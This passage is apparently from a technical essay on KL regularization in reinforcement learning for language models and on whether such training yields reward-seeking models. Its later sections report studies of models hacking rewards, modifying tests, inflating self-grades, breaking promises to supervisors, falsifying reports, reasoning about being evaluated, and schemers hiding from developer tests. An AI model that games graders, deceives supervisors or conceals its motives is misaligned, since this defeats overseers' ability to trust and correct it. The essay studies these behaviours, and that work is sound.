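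Changing the policy affects the average KL estimate by changing the estimate for each output and how often each output occurs. Adding the estimate to the training loss captures only the first effect, and subtracting it from the reward captures only the second. For K1, the first effect averages to zero because probabilities sum to 1, so using K1 in the reward gives the correct expected gradient, while using it in the loss adds only noise. For K3, the correct gradient includes both effects.

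Suppose a policy produces A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, while the reference policy produces each half the time. The table gives the gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of A. When the gradient is positive, the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference.

| Estimator | Placement | Gradient in the example | Training with the model's own fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
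| K1 | reward | 0.20 (correct) | stable |
| K1 | loss | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 | loss | 0.40 | stable |
| K3 | reward | −0.20 | collapse |

Subtracting K3 from the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction, because K3 is large for any output whose probability is far from its reference probability, including outputs that the policy produces too rarely. Here K3 is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B, so the penalty discourages B, which the policy already produces too rarely, and moves the policy further from the reference.

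The last column summarizes experiments in which Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. With K3 in the reward, runs collapsed partly or completely at every β they tried. Of the two stable configurations, K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss at β = 0.05, with relative gains of 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college science for Qwen, and 16 and 4 percent for Llama. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the unbiased gradient. But the same β regularizes with different strength in the two configurations, and smaller coefficients generally gave better results, so this may explain part of the gap.

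GRPO normally puts K3 in the loss. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the resulting gradient is that of the forward KL, and they work out what policy it leads to. They treat a trained policy as a compromise between two opinions about what to write, the reference policy's and the reward's. The tilted policy takes a weighted geometric average of the two, a method known as logarithmic pooling. A policy at which GRPO stops changing has another form:

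π(y) = π_ref(y) / ( 1 − a(y)/β )

where a(y) is the average advantage of y in groups drawn from that same policy. This analysis also leaves out clipping. For right-or-wrong rewards, very large groups and A = 0.1, the success rates compare as follows.

| β | Tilted policy | GRPO with exact reverse KL | GRPO with its usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 26% | 34% |
| 1 | 23% | 45% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | almost 100% | 99.2% |

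The differences are largest for rare successes. Vojnovic and Yun prove that GRPO's success rate in this setting is at least 1/(1 + β²) for any nonzero A, however small. At β = 0.1, if the reference policy solves a prompt once in a billion attempts, GRPO's success rate would be at least 99 percent, compared with 0.002 percent under the tilted policy. The forward KL barely penalizes making a rare output common. In practice, training would have to sample a success first.

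With groups of two outputs, GRPO uses only the order of the two rewards, whereas the tilted policy depends exponentially on the difference between them. If the division by the standard deviation is removed and the penalty's gradient is corrected, GRPO converges to the tilted policy with β multiplied by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of outputs per group.

### Setting β to zero

Much current training omits the KL penalty. The DAPO recipe for reasoning models, which Qiying Yu and colleagues published in 2025, was an influential early example. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) cites it among works that advocate removing the penalty to improve performance. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model for coding and agent tasks, reports omitting the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert reports that Moonshot AI has used neither a penalty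 nor a reference policy in its recipes from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, to Kimi K3.

*Tmax* (2026), which Lambert co-wrote, trains models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, and its final recipe also sets β to zero. According to Lambert, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Runs still often collapsed after 300 steps. The remedies in *Tmax* were larger groups, higher numerical precision in the model's output layer and more reliable test environments. Reducing infrastructure noise could allow a run that would have collapsed at step 300 to train smoothly to step 1,000.

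Lambert gives two broader reasons for the change. First, checkers are harder to exploit than reward models, so there is less exploitation to prevent. Second, in tasks with twenty or more turns, the urgent problem is a mismatch between the policy that generated the samples and the policy that learns from them. The samples may be several updates old, and the generation software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text than the training software does.

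Some recent recipes keep a small penalty. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a Gemma 4 model to write database queries, uses a β of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Without the early penalty, entropy collapsed and accuracy stopped improving sooner. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. Shah and colleagues found that a β of 0.005 stabilized training on outdated samples.

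None of these coefficients can have much effect at the optimum. With right-or-wrong rewards and β at 0.005, the tilted policy's odds of success are e²⁰⁰ times the reference policy's. The penalty must therefore have helped by changing the path that training took. One plausible mechanism involves prompts for which every output in a group gets the same reward. GRPO's advantages are then all zero, so the penalty is the only part of the loss that acts directly on that prompt, and even a weak penalty can counter changes caused by training on other prompts.

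### What limits the policy instead

Recipes without a penalty still limit each update. *GLM-5* keeps PPO's clipping and discards tokens whose probabilities under the training and sampling software differ by more than a factor of two. *Tmax* discards a token when an estimated divergence between the sampling and current policies exceeds a threshold. Lambert describes a similar rule for Kimi.

These clipping limits slow the policy's drift but don't bound the total, because they are measured from a recent version of the policy, which changes during training. If a token's probability rises by 28 percent per batch, the upper clipping limit in *GLM-5*, it can go from one in a million to near certainty in about 56 batches.

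Without the penalty, stopping training limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. *Tmax* evaluates a checkpoint every 100 steps and reports the one with the best score on Terminal-Bench Lite, the easier of its two main benchmarks. Korbak's argument that limits on each update can stand in for the penalty holds exactly if every update finds the exact optimum of expected reward minus η times the KL divergence from the current policy. The result after k updates is then the tilted policy for β = η/k, as with resetting the reference policy. Two hundred updates with η = 20 give a β of 0.1, and stopping earlier gives a larger β. Clipped gradient steps on a neural network only loosely resemble these updates, so a real run has no exact equivalent β.

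*GLM-5* also brings back a reference policy in its last training stage, because training on one objective after another had eroded earlier skills. This stage samples from the model and rewards each token by log(π_teacher/π), where the teachers are checkpoints from earlier stages. Averaged over the model's samples, this reward is minus the reverse KL to the teacher, so the stage has a KL penalty and no other reward.

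### RL's Razor

Even without any such device, reinforcement learning may favour solutions near its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and others using supervised fine-tuning. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with GRPO kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much of theirs.

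To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image network that could be trained to convergence. Its new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many policies were perfect. Forgetting followed the same curve for both training methods when plotted against KL(π₀‖π), the forward KL from the starting model, measured on the new task. A quadratic in this divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. The reverse KL explained 93 percent, and measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58 percent. For the language models, the quadratic in forward KL explained 71 percent. Lambert quotes the 96 percent figure without saying that it comes from the image network.

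Two further experiments suggest that the learned distribution, rather than the algorithm, causes the difference in forgetting. Fine-tuning on the correct labels closest in KL to the starting network's own predictions caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results.

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested these two features separately on the science questions, and found that training on the model's own samples was the one that mattered. A method that only reinforced the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that contrasted right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like fine-tuning.

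The theoretical argument builds on the fact that the conditioned policy is the fully correct policy closest to the reference. Suppose training alternates between keeping a policy's correct outputs and fitting the model to them. Under regularity conditions, it converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀) among the fully correct policies the model can represent. The theorem requires the set of representable policies to be convex, which is generally not true for neural networks.

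The theorem also supports weaker conclusions about ordinary gradient steps than Shenfeld and colleagues suggest. In the earlier example, three correct outputs have probabilities of 10, 22 and 18 percent, and two incorrect ones have 25 percent each. If each output has its own adjustable logit and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward in tiny steps, the correct answers are split 4, 79 and 17 percent when the success rate reaches 99 percent, compared with 20, 44 and 36 under the conditioned policy. As training continues, the second output's probability approaches 100 percent and the divergence approaches 1.51 nats, although a perfect success rate requires only 0.69. Each correct output's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most common correct answer pulls ahead, which is one way training can lose variety.

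A policy that learns from its own samples therefore stays closer to the starting model than one that imitates arbitrary outside text, but not necessarily as close as possible. The theorem and the forgetting curve also use opposite directions of KL. The forward KL from the starting model to the conditioned policy is infinite, because the conditioned policy assigns zero probability to wrong answers that the starting model gives. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism by which divergence on a new task damages old skills, and that they haven't tested the largest models.

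### What remains true without a penalty

Several results about the tilted policy hold for every policy, whatever algorithm produced it. No policy can have a higher expected reward than the frontier value at its divergence from the reference. If a prompt has a base success rate of 1 percent and a trained policy is 2 nats from the reference on that prompt, its success rate is at most 58 percent, even if the training algorithm never computed the divergence. A policy that always succeeds must have a divergence of at least −log A from the reference, where A is the base success rate. Developers can therefore still use the formulas to judge a finished model if they keep a copy of the starting model.

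The exact form of the optimum depends on the penalty. At β = 0, as Dymetman notes, the objective does not include the base model, and every policy that always earns the top reward is optimal. Reward gaps no longer determine the ratio between two outputs' probabilities, nobody can recover the reward from the trained policy, and the Bayesian posterior is no longer the unique solution. There is also no longer a cap of exp(1/β) on how much a reward between 0 and 1 can multiply an output's probability. If the checker has a bug, the policy will learn to exploit it every time unless the limits on each update or the number of updates prevent this, or the policy never samples the exploit.

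The conditioned policy is the closest fully correct policy to the reference, and idealized training from the model's own samples would reach it. Whether a particular run gets near it has to be tested empirically.

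## Whether to expect reward maximizers

The statement that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers can mean any of these claims:

- The trained policy earns the highest expected reward available. This is the sense in which we have used "reward maximizer" so far.
- The trained policy is the optimum of the regularized objective, which under a KL penalty is the tilted policy.
- The trained system pursues reward as a goal.

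None of them implies the next. In the four-output example, a policy that always produces D earns the highest reward, but it isn't the tilted policy at any positive β. The tilted policy is only a set of probabilities, which many different computations could produce. *Physics of RL* (2026), a toy model of how training changes a model's reasoning, mentions the extreme case of a network that memorizes a good action for every training environment and never represents reward.

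In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make the claim about goals testable. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and uses its beliefs about what the grader rewards to guide its behaviour. The definition covers models that want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A reward-seeker may still earn little reward if it is unskilled or wrong about the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a competent reward-seeker behaves just like a model that shares their intentions.

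### The case against

A positive β moves the optimum away from the maximizer, but with a right-or-wrong reward and a small β, the difference is negligible unless correct answers are very rare. The difference matters more when rewards are close together. At a β of 0.05, if two outputs start equally likely and one has a reward 0.01 higher, the optimal policy makes it only 22 percent more probable than the other.

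Training also stops short of the optimum. In the run by Yue and colleagues, the model still failed most attempts at its own training problems after 450 steps. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, add that many current models probably finish training without using some exploits that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. This is good evidence against the claims about maximal reward and the regularized optimum. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a system can pursue something without being good at getting it.

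The remaining premise concerns convergence theorems, which guarantee that certain algorithms end up with the highest-reward policy. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) uses value iteration as an example. This algorithm estimates the value of every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world brought enormous reward, the learner would eventually go there. Turner objects that the theorems don't apply to real agents, because real agents don't explore this exhaustively. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

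The gradient estimates behind PPO and GRPO have the same limitation, since an output that is never sampled contributes nothing to them. A run of ten million samples has about a 1 percent chance of including an exploit that the policy finds once in a billion attempts, but it will include an exploit found once in 10,000 attempts about a thousand times. Turner's premise therefore protects against exploits that are hard to stumble on, such as taking over the computer that stores the reward, but not against easier ones, such as editing a test file.

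In some setups, a model needs little exploration to find the behaviour that maximizes reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) studies a model that writes an answer, grades it between 0 and 1, and receives that grade as its reward. A grade of 1 earns the maximum reward whatever the answer, and the models in the experiments inflated their grades. This shows that models can learn to raise their reward without improving their answers, but not that they pursue reward as a goal.

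Turner also argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't by itself produce "reward optimizers". Turner counts an agent as one if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Selection for reward selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. If every training level has one goal and the goal is the only red object, agents are also selected for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care mainly about it.

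Turner also argues that an agent that already cares about tidying up would have a reason not to press its own reward button, because pressing it would train the agent to press buttons instead of tidying. This argument depends on the agent acquiring its other goals first. Turner concedes that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward in every task, while each task-specific habit is reinforced only in its own task. Turner also concedes not having analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Both gaps matter for language models, because developers now train pretrained models on many kinds of task, and the pretraining data may include a great deal about graders and rewards.

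### The case for

Several features of current training bring its target closer to maximal reward. Many recipes have no KL penalty, and in those that have one, repeatedly resetting the reference policy can greatly weaken it. Longer runs give the policy more time to approach the optimum. Developers who want a system that chooses the best action also have little reason to keep it close to the reference policy for its own sake.

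These points support the claim about maximal reward, at least on training prompts. To draw a conclusion about goals, one also needs an argument that pursuing reward earns more of it than following habits does. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a model with a separate habit for each environment does badly in a new one, while a model that works out what the grader rewards can do well immediately. Each new environment then reinforces the general strategy, much as language models learn general patterns because these help with many texts. But they note that a few habits may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward function.

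*Physics of RL* turns this argument into equations. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those whose reasoning considers reward and those whose reasoning doesn't. Each kind's share of attempts grows when it gets more reward than the other, and its skill improves with use. Both share and skill partly transfer to similar environments. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant because it starts with an advantage that the other approach doesn't overcome in time, or because its skill improves faster.

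When a model trains in many environments, it matters how well reward-seeking and direct skills transfer between them. In simulations where reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills, it became more common as the number of environments grew. More environments could also make up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking. These results depend on the assumed advantage, and the post proposes experiments to measure the quantities in real models but doesn't report any. It also says that reward-seeking may not develop even if training continues forever, because habits can become just as good.

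### Conditioning on a character

The Bayesian reading, which describes the trained model as a conditioned text predictor, does not exclude reward-seekers. A text predictor can write in the voice of many characters, and one of these might be an AI system that reasons about its grader. Conditioning on high reward would make this character more likely if its replies scored well.

If each reply can come from only one character, adding up the tilted probabilities of each character's replies gives

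P*(c₁)/P*(c₂) = P_ref(c₁)/P_ref(c₂) · E_ref[ exp(r/β) | c₁ ] / E_ref[ exp(r/β) | c₂ ]

Suppose the prior odds of a reward-seeking character to an ordinary one are 1 to 10,000. Every reply from the reward-seeking character earns a reward of 0.8, and every reply from the ordinary one earns 0.6. The last ratio is then exp(0.2/β).

| β | Factor | Odds of the reward-seeking character |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 1 to 1,350 |
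| 0.05 | 55 | 1 to 183 |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 485 million | 48,500 to 1 |

At a β of 0.02, the factor is e¹⁰, and the optimal policy writes as the reward-seeking character 69 percent of the time. This policy is an exact posterior of the original text predictor, yet it usually behaves as a reward-seeker, so staying within the original model's distribution doesn't prevent reward-seeking. A much lower prior doesn't give much protection either when β is this small, because an extra 0.14 of reward would make up for prior odds a thousand times lower.

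The example depends on all of a character's replies earning the same reward. Suppose instead that the reward is 1 or 0, and that the reward-seeking character succeeds 80 percent of the time and the ordinary one 60 percent. The gap in average reward is still 0.2, but at a β of 0.02 the factor is only 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and the odds become 1 to 7,500. The odds change little because the optimal policy can keep the ordinary character and make almost all its replies correct. The factor is large only if the ordinary character almost never succeeds. Suppose a faulty test passes the ordinary character's honest solutions once in a million attempts, while the reward-seeking character passes half the time by cheating. The factor is then 500,000, and the odds become 50 to 1.

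This assumes that training can adjust every reply freely. If training can change only how often each character appears, and not how each character replies, the best policy multiplies the odds by the exponential of the gap in average reward divided by β. This restores the factor of 22,026 even for right-or-wrong rewards. A real network is somewhere between these two cases. Selection favours a reward-seeking character most when switching to it is easier to learn than giving better answers in the ordinary character.

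### Several characters for one reward

Conditioning can also leave open which character the model writes as. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training on a reward for helpfulness might produce a model that writes as a very helpful AI or as an AI that is pretending to be helpful. If the two get the same reward on every training prompt, their relative odds stay the same as under the reference policy. So even a run that reached the regularized optimum exactly would not settle the claim about goals.

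Mallen and Shlegeris apply similar reasoning to motivations, whether or not the trained system is still a text predictor. In their behavioural selection model, a motivation gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. Several kinds of motivation can do equally well. A reward-seeker earns high reward because it wants reward. A schemer, in their terms, wants something that its influence after training would bring about, such as long-term power, and earns reward to gain that influence. A mixture of narrow habits can also earn full reward if together they cover the training tasks.

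The motivations that developers intend may do worse than all of these, because an honest model loses reward whenever the grader is wrong. Suppose faulty tests reduce its average reward by 0.02, and training can only change how often each motivation is in control. With a β of 0.005, training then multiplies the odds against the honest model by about 55. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a possible remedy, which is to change the instructions during training to match what the grader rewards.

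Where motivations earn the same reward, which one training produces depends on the prior, and considerations about the prior favour different motivations. A single general goal may be simpler to represent than many habits. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers. Habits require less reasoning, so pressure for speed favours them. Pretraining still strongly influences how current models behave. Training stops well short of the optimum, so Mallen and Shlegeris compare a prediction about motivations to a sample from a posterior. On this view, training can still produce a motivation that earns slightly less reward if its prior is high.

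Developers also choose between models after training. For example, they could test a model by credibly offering it high reward for some harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker should accept, even though the developers would then retrain it, while a schemer that wants to be deployed should refuse. This test could expose reward-seekers, but using it repeatedly might also favour schemers that hide well.

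The behavioural selection model mostly leaves out the order in which a model learns things. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) presents a simulation in which the final solution can depend on which strategies the model happens to explore first. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), notes that the framework also omits the possibility that a capable system may change its motivations by reflecting on them. The framework can also describe any behaviour as a collection of narrow motivations, just as every policy is optimal for some reward, so it makes predictions only when combined with specific claims about the prior.

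### What reward hacking shows

Reasoning models engage in reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways their developers didn't intend. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Some of the model's submissions included exploits designed to reveal information about hidden tests. Such cases show that a model can find unintended ways to earn high reward, but not whether it is a reward-seeker or has a strong habit of attacking tests.

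How hacking generalizes is more informative. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on many kinds of exploitable programming tasks. Both learned to hack and also hacked in new environments with a different structure. The trained gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and both models sought reward more than before training. These results count against the idea that the models only memorized a few tricks, although a broad habit of cheating could still explain them.

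The two models did not become egregiously misaligned. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that learning to hack could make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) found some misalignment of this kind, at rates that varied with the setup. The reward alone evidently doesn't determine what else a model learns from hacking.

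Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model keeps its character when rewarded for acting against it. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded both this model and the original for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests had risen from 8 percent to 82 percent, while the rate with character training was 60 percent. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same.

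We would expect this if character training lowered the prior probability of harmful answers, since a fixed reduction in log-odds matters less as the update grows. But a model whose rules didn't mention harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly, so the delay didn't come specifically from the rule against harm.

The models' reasoning differed more than their behaviour. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, the models with character training first argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34 percent of its harmful answers and often treated the request as an ordinary optimization problem. The models thus reasoned differently depending on the starting model, despite similar rewards and behaviour. If the written reasoning reflects what drives the answers, this supports the view that the prior helps determine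 what character training produces.

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that rewarded hacking. The models with character training learned to hack on new programming tasks, but they still hacked less than the original model on short writing tasks unlike those in training. Character training therefore still affected behavior in some settings, even though the models had learned to hack on programming tasks.

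### Changing the instructions

Inoculation prompting changes what a rewarded hack implies about the model. During training, the developer adds an instruction that allows or requests hacking, and later removes it. In one version, described in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the developer asks the model to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" because this will help find faults in the training environments.

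The odds formula suggests why this might work. Suppose that, without the instruction, an honest character hacks once in a thousand attempts and a dishonest one hacks half the time. Conditioning on a hack then multiplies the odds of the dishonest character over the honest one by 500. If the instruction leads both characters to hack half the time, conditioning on a hack doesn't change the odds.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculation prompts prevented misalignment on standard test questions. But misalignment returned when the test included the inoculation prompt or a harmless prompt of a similar form, even one with the opposite meaning. The models had learned to behave differently depending on superficial features of the prompt.

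Diluting bad examples with good ones had the same result. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful chat, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked it to put its answer in a code template, 25 percent were misaligned.

These results are evidence against the idea that the reward or the rewarded examples alone determine a model's goal, because the instruction during training changes what the model learns from the same kind of behaviour. They also fit the tilted policy, which can have a different character on different prompts. But the evidence is indirect, because Dubiński and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples instead of using reinforcement learning. Misalignment was lower when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, both of which are closer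 to RLVR.

*Shallow Beliefs* reports that another approach, fine-tuning on synthetic documents, didn't protect against misalignment from reward hacking. The instructions in a model's context when it hacks may matter more than what it has read about hacking.

### Models that reason about their graders

Some models reason explicitly about how someone will score or monitor them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracked this during part of the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The model also reasoned more about reward and searched more often for a grading program. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, which also occurred in a test where its length stayed roughly constant.

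The model's reasoning also depended on incentives. In one test, the instructions mentioned an evaluation and said that a high score would prevent the model's deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training, but not when a low score would prevent deployment instead. A verbal habit alone would be unlikely to produce this difference. But reasoning about graders isn't the same as acting on their preferences. In another test, such reasoning increased while the rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change.

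Højmark and colleagues cite stronger evidence from an experiment that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Fable 5 during training. When researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation had been helping it earn reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct test is to change a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark and colleagues did this by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while in the other these preferences are reversed. The documents describe the preferences but never show an AI acting on them.

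The conflict between the grader and the leadership is essential because, if the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might adopt it assuming that users or developers wanted the same thing. Models made this kind of inference in early experiments.

The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint from o3's reinforcement learning, without safety training. They then gave both a programming task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can't finish the task without it.

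| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, both in this test and in a second one that involved falsifying reports. A fixed habit of finishing tasks by any means, or a fixed commitment to honesty, would have produced similar rates in both columns.

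Højmark and colleagues also used neutral preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late checkpoint favored the grader's preference more strongly than the early one, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. When the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, the results changed much less over training. The model had therefore not simply become more responsive to every authority in the documents.

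Training models to hack had a similar effect. The researchers tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks where they learned to modify the tests. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the hacking version and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the shifts are better evidence of a general tendency to follow the grader than the models' cheating is.

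These findings are the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but the trend over training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The documents may also have had side effects, since both sets lowered the rate of broken promises on the early checkpoint well below its original level. When the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, it identified the right authority for most of them, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

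Safety training may remove some of this tendency. In Schoen and Nitishinskaya's log-falsification test, reasoning about oversight and reward fell from 54.9 percent of samples in the late checkpoint to 2.7 percent in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. But on an impossible programming task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about graders in the first test or had only stopped writing it down.

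*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) argues that reward-seeking explains less of what models do in everyday use. It distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes instilled by training. For example, a model may keep overstating its success even after acknowledging that the user would rather it stopped. A system that was adapting to please the user, or a judge with the user's preferences, should change its behaviour at that point. The post accepts that models adapt to what they believe graders want, and cites the experiments with contrasting documents. In the comments, a researcher from that project replied that models also regularly hack rewards in ordinary programming work.

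The two views are compatible if reward-seeking depends on context, as Højmark and colleagues expect. A model could act on its beliefs about the grader in programming tasks that resemble its training, and act on habit in most conversations. Repeating the contrasting-documents experiment on ordinary user requests would test this. If the model mostly acts on habit there, the documents should make little difference to its behavior.
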